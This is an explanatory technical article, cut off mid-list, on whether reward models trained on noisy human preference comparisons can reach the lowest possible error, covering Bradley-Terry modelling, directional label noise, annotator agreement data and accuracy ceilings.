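# Can reward models trained only on noisy human preferences reach the lowest possible error?

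## What does a reward model learn from, and which error could be optimal?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's answers, where a higher score should mean a better answer. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. From many such choices, the reward model learns to predict which answer an annotator would pick. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

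*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says that RLHF emerged to tackle problems that are hard to specify. For example, nobody can write a formula for a tactful reply to a nervous speaker, but most people can choose between two replies, so reward models learn from comparisons. Professional workforces produce the comparisons for the most popular models. Other language models can also produce them, and academic work finds these synthetic comparisons about as useful as human ones, though the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive asset.

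The choices are judgements and can be wrong, whoever makes them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts them with the labels in a mathematical dataset. Annotators work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, reasonable people may disagree, and they may prefer a confident answer that is false. The gold label (or clean label) is the judgement that the reward model is meant to reproduce, and the noisy label is the one that the annotator recorded. The simplest way to train a reward model is to fit the noisy labels as they are. The question is whether any other method, given the same noisy labels, could come closer to the gold ones.

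The question is hard because annotators make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts two cases. In the first, a user asks for an appointment at 10 AM, and one of the two replies changes the time to 2 PM. Hardly anyone will get that comparison wrong. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers reassurance. Annotators who value comfort may choose the reassuring reply even where the intended judgement favours the practical one.

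### From comparisons to scores

The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer on top. It reads a prompt together with an answer, and the extra layer turns the network's internal representation of the last token into a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests that dates from 1952:

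P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If the first answer scores one point more than the second, the model predicts that annotators will prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points more, 88% of the time. Training minimises the average loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), over the recorded comparisons. At a gap of one point, a comparison that agrees with the scores has a loss of 0.31 and one that contradicts them has a loss of 1.31, so each contradiction pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

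Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 65 choose the first. The average loss is lowest where σ(r₁ − r₂) = 0.65, so the reward gap r₁ − r₂ is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. The 35 votes for the second answer make the gap smaller. The loss depends only on gaps between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward leaves each predicted probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

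Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about annotators that is sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model to hold. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each answer and picks the answer with the larger sum. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Because that distribution is symmetric around zero, individuals may err in either direction, but the annotators as a group do not favour any kind of answer.

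Sun and colleagues also note that reward modelling data are sparse, because a given answer typically appears in a single comparison. By contrast, in the public chatbot arena, where people vote on pairs of competing language models, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. An answer's quality can't be estimated from one comparison, so the network has to pool evidence across similar answers. In practice, the counterpart of "more labels on a pair" in the theory is more labels on pairs that the network treats as similar.

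### The same task as classification

Most theory about wrong labels comes from the study of binary classification, and reward modelling can be treated as a case of it. Let x stand for a prompt with an ordered pair of answers, and let the label y be +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is. The classifier's score is the difference between the two answers' rewards, g(x) = r₁ − r₂, and its sign is the prediction. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that the Bradley-Terry loss then becomes the ordinary logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))). Unlike an image or an email, a pair can be reversed by swapping its answers, which changes the sign of both y and g(x).

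The translation cannot represent ties. Some annotators mark two answers as equally good, and developers have often discarded those pairs. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) criticises this practice because it loses data.

The clean posterior η(x) is the probability that the first answer of pair x is better according to the gold label. It need not be 0 or 1. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) explicitly allows values in between, and reserves the word "noise" for the further uncertainty that labelling adds. For example, η might be 0.6 for a pair of answers because the right choice depends on who is asking, which the prompt does not specify.

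Suppose there are three equally common kinds of pair, A, B and C, with η equal to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively.

The *risk* of a classifier is the probability that it contradicts the gold label on a randomly drawn pair. A classifier that always picks the first answer errs with probability 0.1 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.8 on C, so its risk is 0.433.

The *Bayes classifier* picks the more probable gold label for every pair, which is the first answer on A and B and the second on C. Its risk is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or 0.233. No classifier can do better, because the remaining error comes from uncertainty in the gold labels.

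*Excess risk* is a classifier's risk minus the Bayes risk, which is 0.2 here for the classifier that always picks the first answer. We can also compute it by averaging over pairs, where a pair contributes |2η − 1| if the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier and zero otherwise. The always-first classifier disagrees only on C, which contributes 0.6 and makes up a third of the pairs, so the average is again 0.2. Mistakes on nearly balanced pairs, where η is close to 1/2, add little to the excess risk.

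*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing, from the classifiers that a given network can represent, the one with the lowest average loss on the training labels, which here are noisy and uncorrected. Suppose each kind of pair has ten recorded labels, and they favour the first answer 8 times on A, 4 times on B and 3 times on C. If the loss counts errors, ERM picks the first answer on A and the second on B and C, which contradicts 9 of the 30 labels. The Bayes classifier picks the first answer on B, so it would contradict 11. ERM is therefore wrong on B, with an excess risk of 0.2/3, or 0.067. A thousand labels would correct this error if the four votes out of ten were due to chance, but would reinforce it if they came from a bias that the annotators share.

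The number of errors is a discontinuous objective that is hard to minimise (Im and Grigas, 2023, *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*). Practitioners instead minimise a smooth surrogate loss, such as the Bradley-Terry loss.

A *minimax lower bound* is a level of excess risk that every learning method must reach or exceed, on average over training sets, on at least one problem in a given class. For example, a class might contain two problems, each with a single pair, where η is 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. The learner gets one gold label without knowing which problem it faces. Its best strategy is to trust the label, which is wrong 40% of the time and then leads to an excess risk of 0.2, so the bound is 0.08. With three gold labels and a majority vote, the bound drops to 0.07, and with 101 labels to roughly 0.004. The bound approaches zero as gold labels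 accumulate, but it may not do so with noisy labels.

"Optimal" can mean two things. A method may drive excess risk to zero and so match the Bayes classifier, or it may only match the minimax lower bound. If that bound stays above zero, a method that matches it may still pick the worse answer on a sizeable share of pairs. Proving ERM optimal in the second sense therefore does not prove it optimal in the first.

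### How a wrong label gets into the data

The standard noise model has two flip rates for each pair x. The annotator records the wrong label with probability ρ₊(x) when the first answer is truly better and ρ₋(x) when the second is. The noisy posterior η̃(x) is the probability that the recorded label favours the first answer.

A record in favour of the first answer can arise in two ways. Either the first answer is better, with probability η, and the annotator gets it right, with probability 1 − ρ₊; or the second is better, with probability 1 − η, and the annotator gets it wrong, with probability ρ₋. Adding the two gives

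η̃ = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η + ρ₋.

Menon and colleagues derived this formula for general noise in 2016. Im and Grigas built their bounds on it, and Pan and colleagues now use it for reward models trained on yes-or-no ratings of single answers rather than on comparisons between pairs. The factor 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ compresses the posterior, and the term ρ₋ shifts it. With η = 0.8, ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the noisy posterior is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.58, so the first answer keeps its majority, but by a much smaller margin.

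The theory assumes that ρ₊ + ρ₋ is less than one. If the sum were exactly one, η̃ would equal ρ₋ for every η, and the records would carry no information about the gold label. When the sum is less than one, anyone who knows the flip rates can recover η from η̃ using η = (η̃ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

However, the flip rates are usually unknown, and as Pan and colleagues stress, noisy labels alone do not in general reveal them. The 0.58 just computed could equally come from a pair with η = 0.4, ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.3, where the *second* answer is more likely to be the preferred one. Even an unlimited number of noisy labels would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same 0.58.

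### From constant flips to directional noise

How much harm noise does depends less on how many labels are wrong than on what the flip rates depend on.

Constant noise is the mildest kind. Every label has the same chance ρ < ½ of being wrong, so the formula reduces to η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½). All posteriors move towards one half by the same factor, and none crosses it. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that launched RLHF in deep reinforcement learning assumed that people choose uniformly at random 10% of the time. Half of all random choices are right, so this amounts to constant noise with ρ = 0.05. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper never explained the 10% figure.

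Flip rates can also depend on the label but not on the pair, so that ρ₊ and ρ₋ are two different constants. This can be a serious problem for images of cats and dogs. For pairs of answers, the label only means "the first one" or "the second one", so such noise is a bias towards answers in a certain position. Suppose that annotators favour the answer on the left, with ρ₊ = 0.05 and ρ₋ = 0.25. If a coin toss decides which answer goes on the left, the bias helps each answer as often as it hurts it, leaving constant noise at a rate of 0.15. Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this. Swapping the two answers only changes the sign of r₁ − r₂, so reshuffling the order within pairs, even after labelling, does not change the loss. The argument requires an answer's position to be unrelated to its content.

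Instance-only noise varies from pair to pair but doesn't depend on which answer is better, so ρ₊(x) = ρ₋(x). Annotators produce it when they are tired or when questions are beyond their expertise, provided that they err equally often in both directions. The noise compresses the posterior toward one half by an amount that differs between pairs, but no posterior crosses one half as long as the noise rate stays below one half. Menon and colleagues conclude that the Bayes classifier for noisy labels is also the Bayes classifier for gold labels, and that a method that learns the former also learns the latter, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

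Sun and colleagues make the natural assumption that annotators find close calls harder. In their model, the chance of a correct label rises from one half, when two answers are equally good, towards one as the difference in quality grows. In their worked example, the qualities of a prompt's answers follow a bell curve, annotators discriminate only modestly, and about 67.5% of labels are correct. With ten times the variance in quality, 84% are correct. Even when about a third of the labels are wrong overall, the correct label is still the more likely one for every pair of answers that differ in quality.

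Directional noise is the general case, in which the flip rates ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) vary across pairs and differ from each other. A bias toward long answers is one example. If the short answer comes first, annotators who should choose it might pick the long one 30% of the time, while those who should choose the long one pick the short one only 5% of the time. Then ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.05. Swapping the answers also swaps the rates, giving ρ₊ = 0.05 and ρ₋ = 0.3. The two rates are equal when averaged over both orders, so a check for position bias would find nothing. Annotators favor the long answer in either position, so shuffling the order doesn't remove the bias.

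With η = 0.6 in favour of the short answer, these rates give η̃ = 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.44. The majority of noisy labels now favours the other answer, and a model that learns this majority has an excess risk of 0.2 on the pair. The overall share of wrong labels is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%. If both rates were 0.2, the share would still be 20%, but the noisy posterior would be 0.56 and the excess risk would be zero. A single error rate per pair is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise by a single rate per pair, whereas Pan and colleagues estimate one rate for each direction.

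More generally, most noisy labels favour the first answer only where η exceeds (½ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). For the annotators who prefer longer answers, that threshold is 0.69. Short answers with η between 0.5 and 0.69 therefore lose their majority in the noisy labels, while clear-cut pairs keep the correct majority.

Preference data is likely to contain this kind of noise. Lambert lists biases towards verbose answers, certain formatting, flattery of the user's stated views, and appealing openings. Nishimori and colleagues mention annotators who favour GPT-4's output over GPT-3's regardless of quality. All of these biases depend on the content of an answer. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, they move the centre of the annotators' bias away from zero, which the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model rules out.

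Whether a taste for long answers is an error or a preference the reward model should learn depends on how the gold label is defined. If the developer wants whatever annotators choose on average, then by definition there is no directional noise and the recorded majority is right. The noise model applies only once someone has specified which judgement the reward model should reproduce, and for many prompts nobody has done so very precisely.

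### Four quantities that go by the name of error

The error of a reward model can mean any of four quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The easiest error to measure is disagreement with noisy test labels. Developers hold back part of the dataset and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator picked. The test labels come from the same process as the training labels, so they share the same biases.

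Excess risk on gold labels is how much more often the model picks the truly worse answer than the Bayes classifier would. Measuring it requires gold labels, which are scarce or absent in most projects. The theory of noisy labels bounds this quantity, and it is the one for which it makes sense to ask whether ERM is optimal. Like any risk, it is an average over a particular population of pairs, so low excess risk on easy pairs does not guarantee low excess risk on hard ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse habits of format or refusal but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

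A reward model can also make errors in the reward values. Suppose three answers have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the model assigns them 0, 0.1 and 5. It ranks every pair correctly, so its excess risk is zero, but the gaps between its rewards are badly off. Sun and colleagues argue that picking the best of several samples requires only the correct order. But reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift also uses the sizes of the gaps, because it weighs each gain in reward against the penalty.

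Developers ultimately care about the loss in the trained policy, meaning how far the final language model falls short of the best one available. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders all answers correctly yields a policy better than the starting one, though not necessarily the best. This condition includes answers that no annotator saw, and Ackermann and colleagues show why that matters. As reinforcement learning proceeds, the language model's answers become less like those in the comparison data. The reward model becomes inaccurate on them, and its scores keep climbing while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls. They show that even unlimited comparisons of the original kind may not lead to the best policy. This shortfall can arise even with flawless labels, so correcting annotation noise can't be expected to remove it.

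### The accuracy ceiling and the noise floor

The first two of these quantities, disagreement with noisy test labels and excess risk on gold labels, are the ones most often confused. A single pair of answers is enough to show the difference. Suppose annotators split 65 to 35 in favour of the first answer, and the gold label certainly agrees with the majority.

A reward model tested on this pair against fresh labels from the same annotators will match 65% of them if it picks the first answer and 35% if it picks the second. The accuracy ceiling is 65%, because the text doesn't show which labels will favor the second answer. Over a whole dataset, the ceiling is the average across pairs of the larger of η̃ and 1 − η̃, which depends only on how much annotators disagree.

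The noise floor is the excess risk on gold labels that remains no matter how many noisy labels one collects. For this pair, it is zero. A majority vote of 11 annotators would pick the wrong answer about 15% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 would do so only about 0.1% of the time. With enough labels, the model always prefers the first answer, which matches the gold label, although its accuracy measured against the noisy labels stays at 65%.

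If the labels split the same way but the majority is wrong, a model that has learned the majority preference still agrees with 65% of fresh labels, which is still the best possible score. But it contradicts the gold label every time, so the error floor on this pair rises from zero to one. If one pair in ten were like this and the majority were right on the rest, a model that had learned every majority preference would have an excess risk of 10%, and a test on noisy labels would not reveal this. A model that got those pairs right would even score lower on the test, because it would agree with 35% of the labels on them instead of 65%.

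## How much do annotators disagree, and what does that cap?

The 65–35 split in the last example is invented. Teams that ask two people to compare the same pair of answers usually find that they agree 60 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. This disagreement limits the accuracy a reward model can score. The limit differs from the agreement rate, although many people assume the two are equal.

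### Agreement rates from 2020 to 2026

One of the earliest measurements of annotator agreement comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which paid labelers picked the better of two summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Most pairs got a single label, but 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On summaries from one small model, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% (±4 points) of the time. When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%.

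*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Many academic groups still use Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which came from the project that Bai, Jones and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of that data. Wu also had 50 people recruited online judge pairs from the dataset, and their choices matched the recorded labels 56.1% of the time.

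Agreement is similar in recent datasets. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% for people who judged 300 sampled pairs.

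Agreement drops when annotators have more than two options. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose among four labels. All three chose the same label on 39% of items and exactly two did on 53%, so a random pair of annotators agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, two crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each pair on a scale that allowed ties. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, though some of those disagreements were only between a tie and a preference.

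Agreement seems to be far higher in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) than in all of these datasets. They collected 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators and report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. However, they calculated kappa after keeping only the three most similar of each pair's three to five annotations and dropping the pairs where even those three were far apart. Choosing the most similar annotations inflates kappa, because even if five annotators each flipped a coin, at least three would agree. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale that the annotators used, but it still raises kappa. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the unfiltered annotations of MultiPref and of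 HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, and got kappas of 0.268 and 0.389.

### Which comparisons divide annotators

People disagree more on close calls, at least for summaries. In the 2020 study, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same model, and about 80% when comparing a model's summary with a person's. This fits the assumption of Sun and colleagues that annotators err more when answers are nearly equal.

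Jha found no such pattern in MultiPref. He sorted the pairs of answers by the gap in overall quality between the two models that wrote them, and compared the majority labels of experts with those of crowd workers. The labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from closely matched models and on 51.4% of pairs from the most unequal ones. This gap is only a rough guide to the difference between two particular answers, though, since the weaker model sometimes writes the better one.

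Subject matter affects agreement more clearly. For the research reports, kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, but 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts.

Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement was higher for helpfulness (69.0%) than for safety (66.5%), so harm is not always easier to judge. Agreement in that project fell to 61.7% when annotators gave one overall verdict instead. For an overall verdict, annotators have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and they evidently weigh them differently.

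### Taste, vague prompts and carelessness

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces annotator disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random from systematic variation within each. Whether the variation is systematic matters most for the noise floor, because only systematic variation can lead most annotators to prefer the worse answer.

Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and assigned causes to the disagreements, often several per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of contested pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, vague prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. One vague prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's advantages, and the other displayed its command prompt. Zhang and colleagues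 conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. But they agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of 0.58 and 0.59), so the percentages are rough.

Annotators seldom mention style when they explain their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify annotators' written reasons and found stylistic ones in only 5.9%. The paper credits its instructions, which told annotators to focus on substance. This may be right, and the sample was also broader than the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues read. But people are often wrong about why they chose something. Wu recalls a classic experiment in which people picked the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave position as a reason.

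Careless work also causes some of the disagreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor added human reviews and automated checks. The project eventually discarded about half of all annotations, though some of these may still have been useful. In the 2020 summarisation project, leaving out the labelers with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model, and labels given with low confidence were still better than no labels.

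### Judgements with no stable preference behind them

All of these explanations assume that each annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often false. They start from 1960s survey research in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They argue that some annotators have no opinion and answer because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention, or misread the task.

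The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same annotator's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 cases. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated one phrasing of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and another phrasing at 0.

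Ratings of single items probably drift more than choices between two answers, and a rating can move by 20 points without changing which answer is rated higher. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. They attribute 57% of inconsistencies to people having no preference at all, but that figure comes from 44 cases they selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common such judgements are overall.

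A small retest gives more direct evidence for choices between answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall rate is uncertain by about ten points either way. Still, participants matched their own earlier choices about as often as different annotators agree with each other in other datasets. If this holds more widely, much of the apparent difference in taste between annotators is inconsistency within each annotator, which is in tension with the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues.

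Wu asked participants to choose the better of two answers and then justify their choice. On 200 trials, the justification page showed them the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They failed to notice on 91% of those trials, and many went on to praise the rejected answer. So people don't hold their choices firmly, at least when they can no longer see the other answer. The experiment did not test whether they would choose differently if asked again.

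Wavering would be harmless if it only reflected weak preferences, because a reward model can learn those from enough labels. Someone who picks the first answer 75% of the time, for example, has a weak preference for it. In noise models, such wavering pulls η̃ towards one half without pushing it across. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the wavering leans in one direction, which would make it directional noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself might explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, however, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has no room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing highly inconsistent annotators would improve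 a reward model.

### What an agreement rate says about the accuracy ceiling

The margin of a pair, m = |2η̃ − 1|, is 0 when annotators split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. A 65–35 split has a margin of 0.3.

Two annotators who vote independently agree if both pick the first answer or both pick the second. The probability is η̃² + (1 − η̃)², which equals (1 + m²)/2. The best possible model always picks the majority's answer and matches a fresh vote with probability (1 + m)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives the agreement rate A and the ceiling:

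A = (1 + E[m²])/2 and ceiling = (1 + E[m])/2.

Since m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so the ceiling is at least A. And since the average of a square is at least the square of the average, E[m] is at most √(2A − 1). Together,

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

An agreement rate of 73% leaves the ceiling uncertain by 11 points, between 73% and 84%. If every pair is equally contested, m² = 0.46 and m = 0.68 on all of them, so the ceiling is 84%. If 46% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, agreement is still 73%, because 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73, but the ceiling is also 73%. A third vote on each pair does not narrow this range, because the chance that three voters are unanimous is (1 + 3E[m²])/4, which depends on the same average as A. Narrowing it takes at least four votes per pair.

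The derivation assumes that annotators vote independently, choose between two options, and come from the same pool as the annotators who provided the test labels. It also applies when one person labels the same comparisons at two different times. If their choices match 68% of the time, even a model built for that person alone could predict at most 80% of their fresh choices.

So the agreement rate is the lowest value the ceiling can have, though researchers often treat it as the highest. The paper on research reports, for example, calls its 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) list many examples of this belief and refute it by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They generated two artificial annotators who label items at random with known probabilities, trained a simple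 classifier on their labels, and tested it on 100 further items. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with the annotators was 0.35. The model did better because it always gives the likelier label, whereas each annotator sometimes gives the less likely one. These numbers also fit the formulas. When the two labels are equally common, the annotators' kappa estimates E[m²] and an ideal model's kappa estimates E[m], which must then lie between 0.16 and its square root, 0.40.

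In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the two annotators different standards, and the model still often beat the annotators' agreement with each other. It fell short when it had too little of the information the annotators used.

### How close reward models come

Few projects report both an agreement rate and a model's accuracy on similar pairs. The table has five such cases: three from the 2020 summarisation study, one from InstructGPT and one from the research reports. Each accuracy is for a reward model, except in the last row, where a model writes grading criteria for each query.

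| Comparisons | Annotator agreement | Possible range of the ceiling | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries by a small model | 68.6% | 68.6–80.5% | 70.8% |
| Reddit summaries by a model trained with RLHF | 60.4% | 60.4–72.8% | 62.3% |
| Summaries of news articles | 66.9% | 66.9–79.1% | 66.5% |
| InstructGPT answers | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 72.4% |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 71.4–82.7% | 65.7% |

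In the first two rows, the model agrees with labelers slightly more often than labelers agree with each other, which would be impossible if agreement between labelers were an upper limit on the model's agreement with them. However, the differences are within sampling error, and the agreement rates in the second and third rows are uncertain by four to six points.

All five accuracies lie near or below the bottom of their range. They could be at the ceiling only if nearly every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, which is unlikely because agreement rises gradually from hard comparisons to easy ones. If margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, agreement would be 67% and the ceiling 75%. The reward model for news summaries would then be about eight points below the ceiling. The model for research reports, at 65.7%, is more than five points below any possible ceiling, although the paper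 attributes the remaining error mostly to ambiguous pairs. If the test labels were majority votes of the three experts, the shortfall would be larger, since a majority is easier to predict than a single vote.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs with five votes on every pair, reports a ceiling of 74.1%, the average share of votes that went to the winning side. That share is too high because with only five votes, even coin flips would give 69%. The published averages imply that two designers agreed about 57.5% of the time, if "split" pairs are those with a three-to-two vote. No model could then match more than 69% of new individual votes. The ceiling also depends on how many votes determined each test label, so an accuracy figure means little without that number. Against the majority of five votes, a perfect model might score as high as 83% if every pair were equally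 contested, so the warning in *TASTE* that any accuracy above 78% is suspect is too strict.

We can't work out a ceiling for most published accuracies, because datasets rarely keep several votes per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 70.6% accuracy for one of its reward models on a benchmark of human preferences, where earlier open models scored between 59% and 64%. We can't tell from that score how much of the remaining error comes from the model and how much from annotator disagreement. The same model scores 75.1% on a companion benchmark where one answer is unambiguously correct. Annotator disagreement can't explain its mistakes there, which hints that some of its error on the preference benchmark also comes from the model.

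A reward model's confidence does not reliably show how much annotators disagree, so measuring disagreement requires repeated votes. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, and its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.22 points where they were divided. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings for each answer to open-ended questions and found that reward models track human ratings less well when answers are similar in quality or people disagree about them. Lower accuracy on such pairs may reflect a lower ceiling rather than a fault in the model.

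### Agreement on the wrong answer

None of these calculations uses a gold label, so a high agreement rate is compatible with a high noise floor.

In the news summaries, it is hard to tell whether labelers agree because they judge quality well or because they share a bias. A rule that always picks the longer summary matches labelers 62.4% of the time, not far below the 66.9% at which they match each other. Longer summaries may be better, since they can cover more of the article, or labelers may share a bias toward length. The votes would look the same either way. The test-retest checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would not distinguish the two explanations either. They point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant something else.

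Language models that label data agree with each other more than people do, over 90% of the time in *TaP*. Models with similar training may share the same biases, so their higher agreement does not mean their labels are closer to the gold ones.

Comparing two groups of annotators can reveal an error that members of one group share, but it takes many votes on each pair. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. On 9.2% of them, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners. If each pair has one truly better answer, one group was unanimously wrong on each of those pairs. But chance alone could explain this, without any lasting difference between the groups. If all four people came from a single population that splits 80–20 on every pair, the experts and crowd workers would choose opposite winners on 11%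 of the pairs where each group was unanimous.

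## Can any method trained on the same noisy labels do better?

ERM follows the majority of annotators even where they share a bias. Another method might give less weight to suspicious labels, discard some of them, or estimate the flip rates. In 2023, Im and Grigas asked whether any such method can beat ERM when ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) vary freely from pair to pair and there are no gold labels. They proved that ERM's excess risk is at most proportional to the amount of noise, plus an error that vanishes with more data. They also proved that every method has an excess risk proportional to the noise on at least one problem. They concluded that ERM is optimal. Their constants leave a wide gap between the two bounds. A closer calculation narrows it to a factor of two, and a method that guesses at random on contested pairs can close the remaining gap.

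### How far noisy labels can mislead ERM

The upper bound is easiest to see for the 0-1 loss, which counts errors. Let ν be the share of recorded labels that differ from the gold label. Suppose we test a classifier on the same pairs against both the gold labels and the noisy ones. The results can differ only on pairs with a wrong label, so the two error rates differ by at most ν.

Now suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and that the Bayes classifier has an error rate of 15% against gold labels. Its error rate against noisy labels is then at most 25%. If the network can represent the Bayes classifier, ERM with plenty of data finds a classifier that does at least as well against noisy labels. Going back to gold labels can add another 10 points, so ERM's true error rate is at most 35%, which is 20 points above the Bayes classifier's. In general,

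excess risk of ERM ≤ 2ν + estimation error,

where the estimation error shrinks to zero as noisy labels accumulate.

The factor of two arises because wrong labels can make the best classifier look worse than it is and also make a bad one look better. Each effect can be as large as the fraction of wrong labels, and both can occur at once. Suppose gold labels are certain and annotators make mistakes only within the 10% of pairs where a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one. If they choose the long answer 51% of the time on those pairs, only 5.1% of all labels are wrong. But with enough labels, ERM learns to prefer the long answer on all those pairs, and its excess risk is 10%.

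Im and Grigas prove a more general bound, which also covers surrogate losses. It rests on three assumptions:

1. For every pair, ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a constant below one.
2. On any pair, the loss for one label differs from the loss for the opposite label by at most a constant C. For the 0-1 loss, C is 1. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference is exactly the size of the reward gap |r₁ − r₂|, so C is the largest gap that the model can produce.
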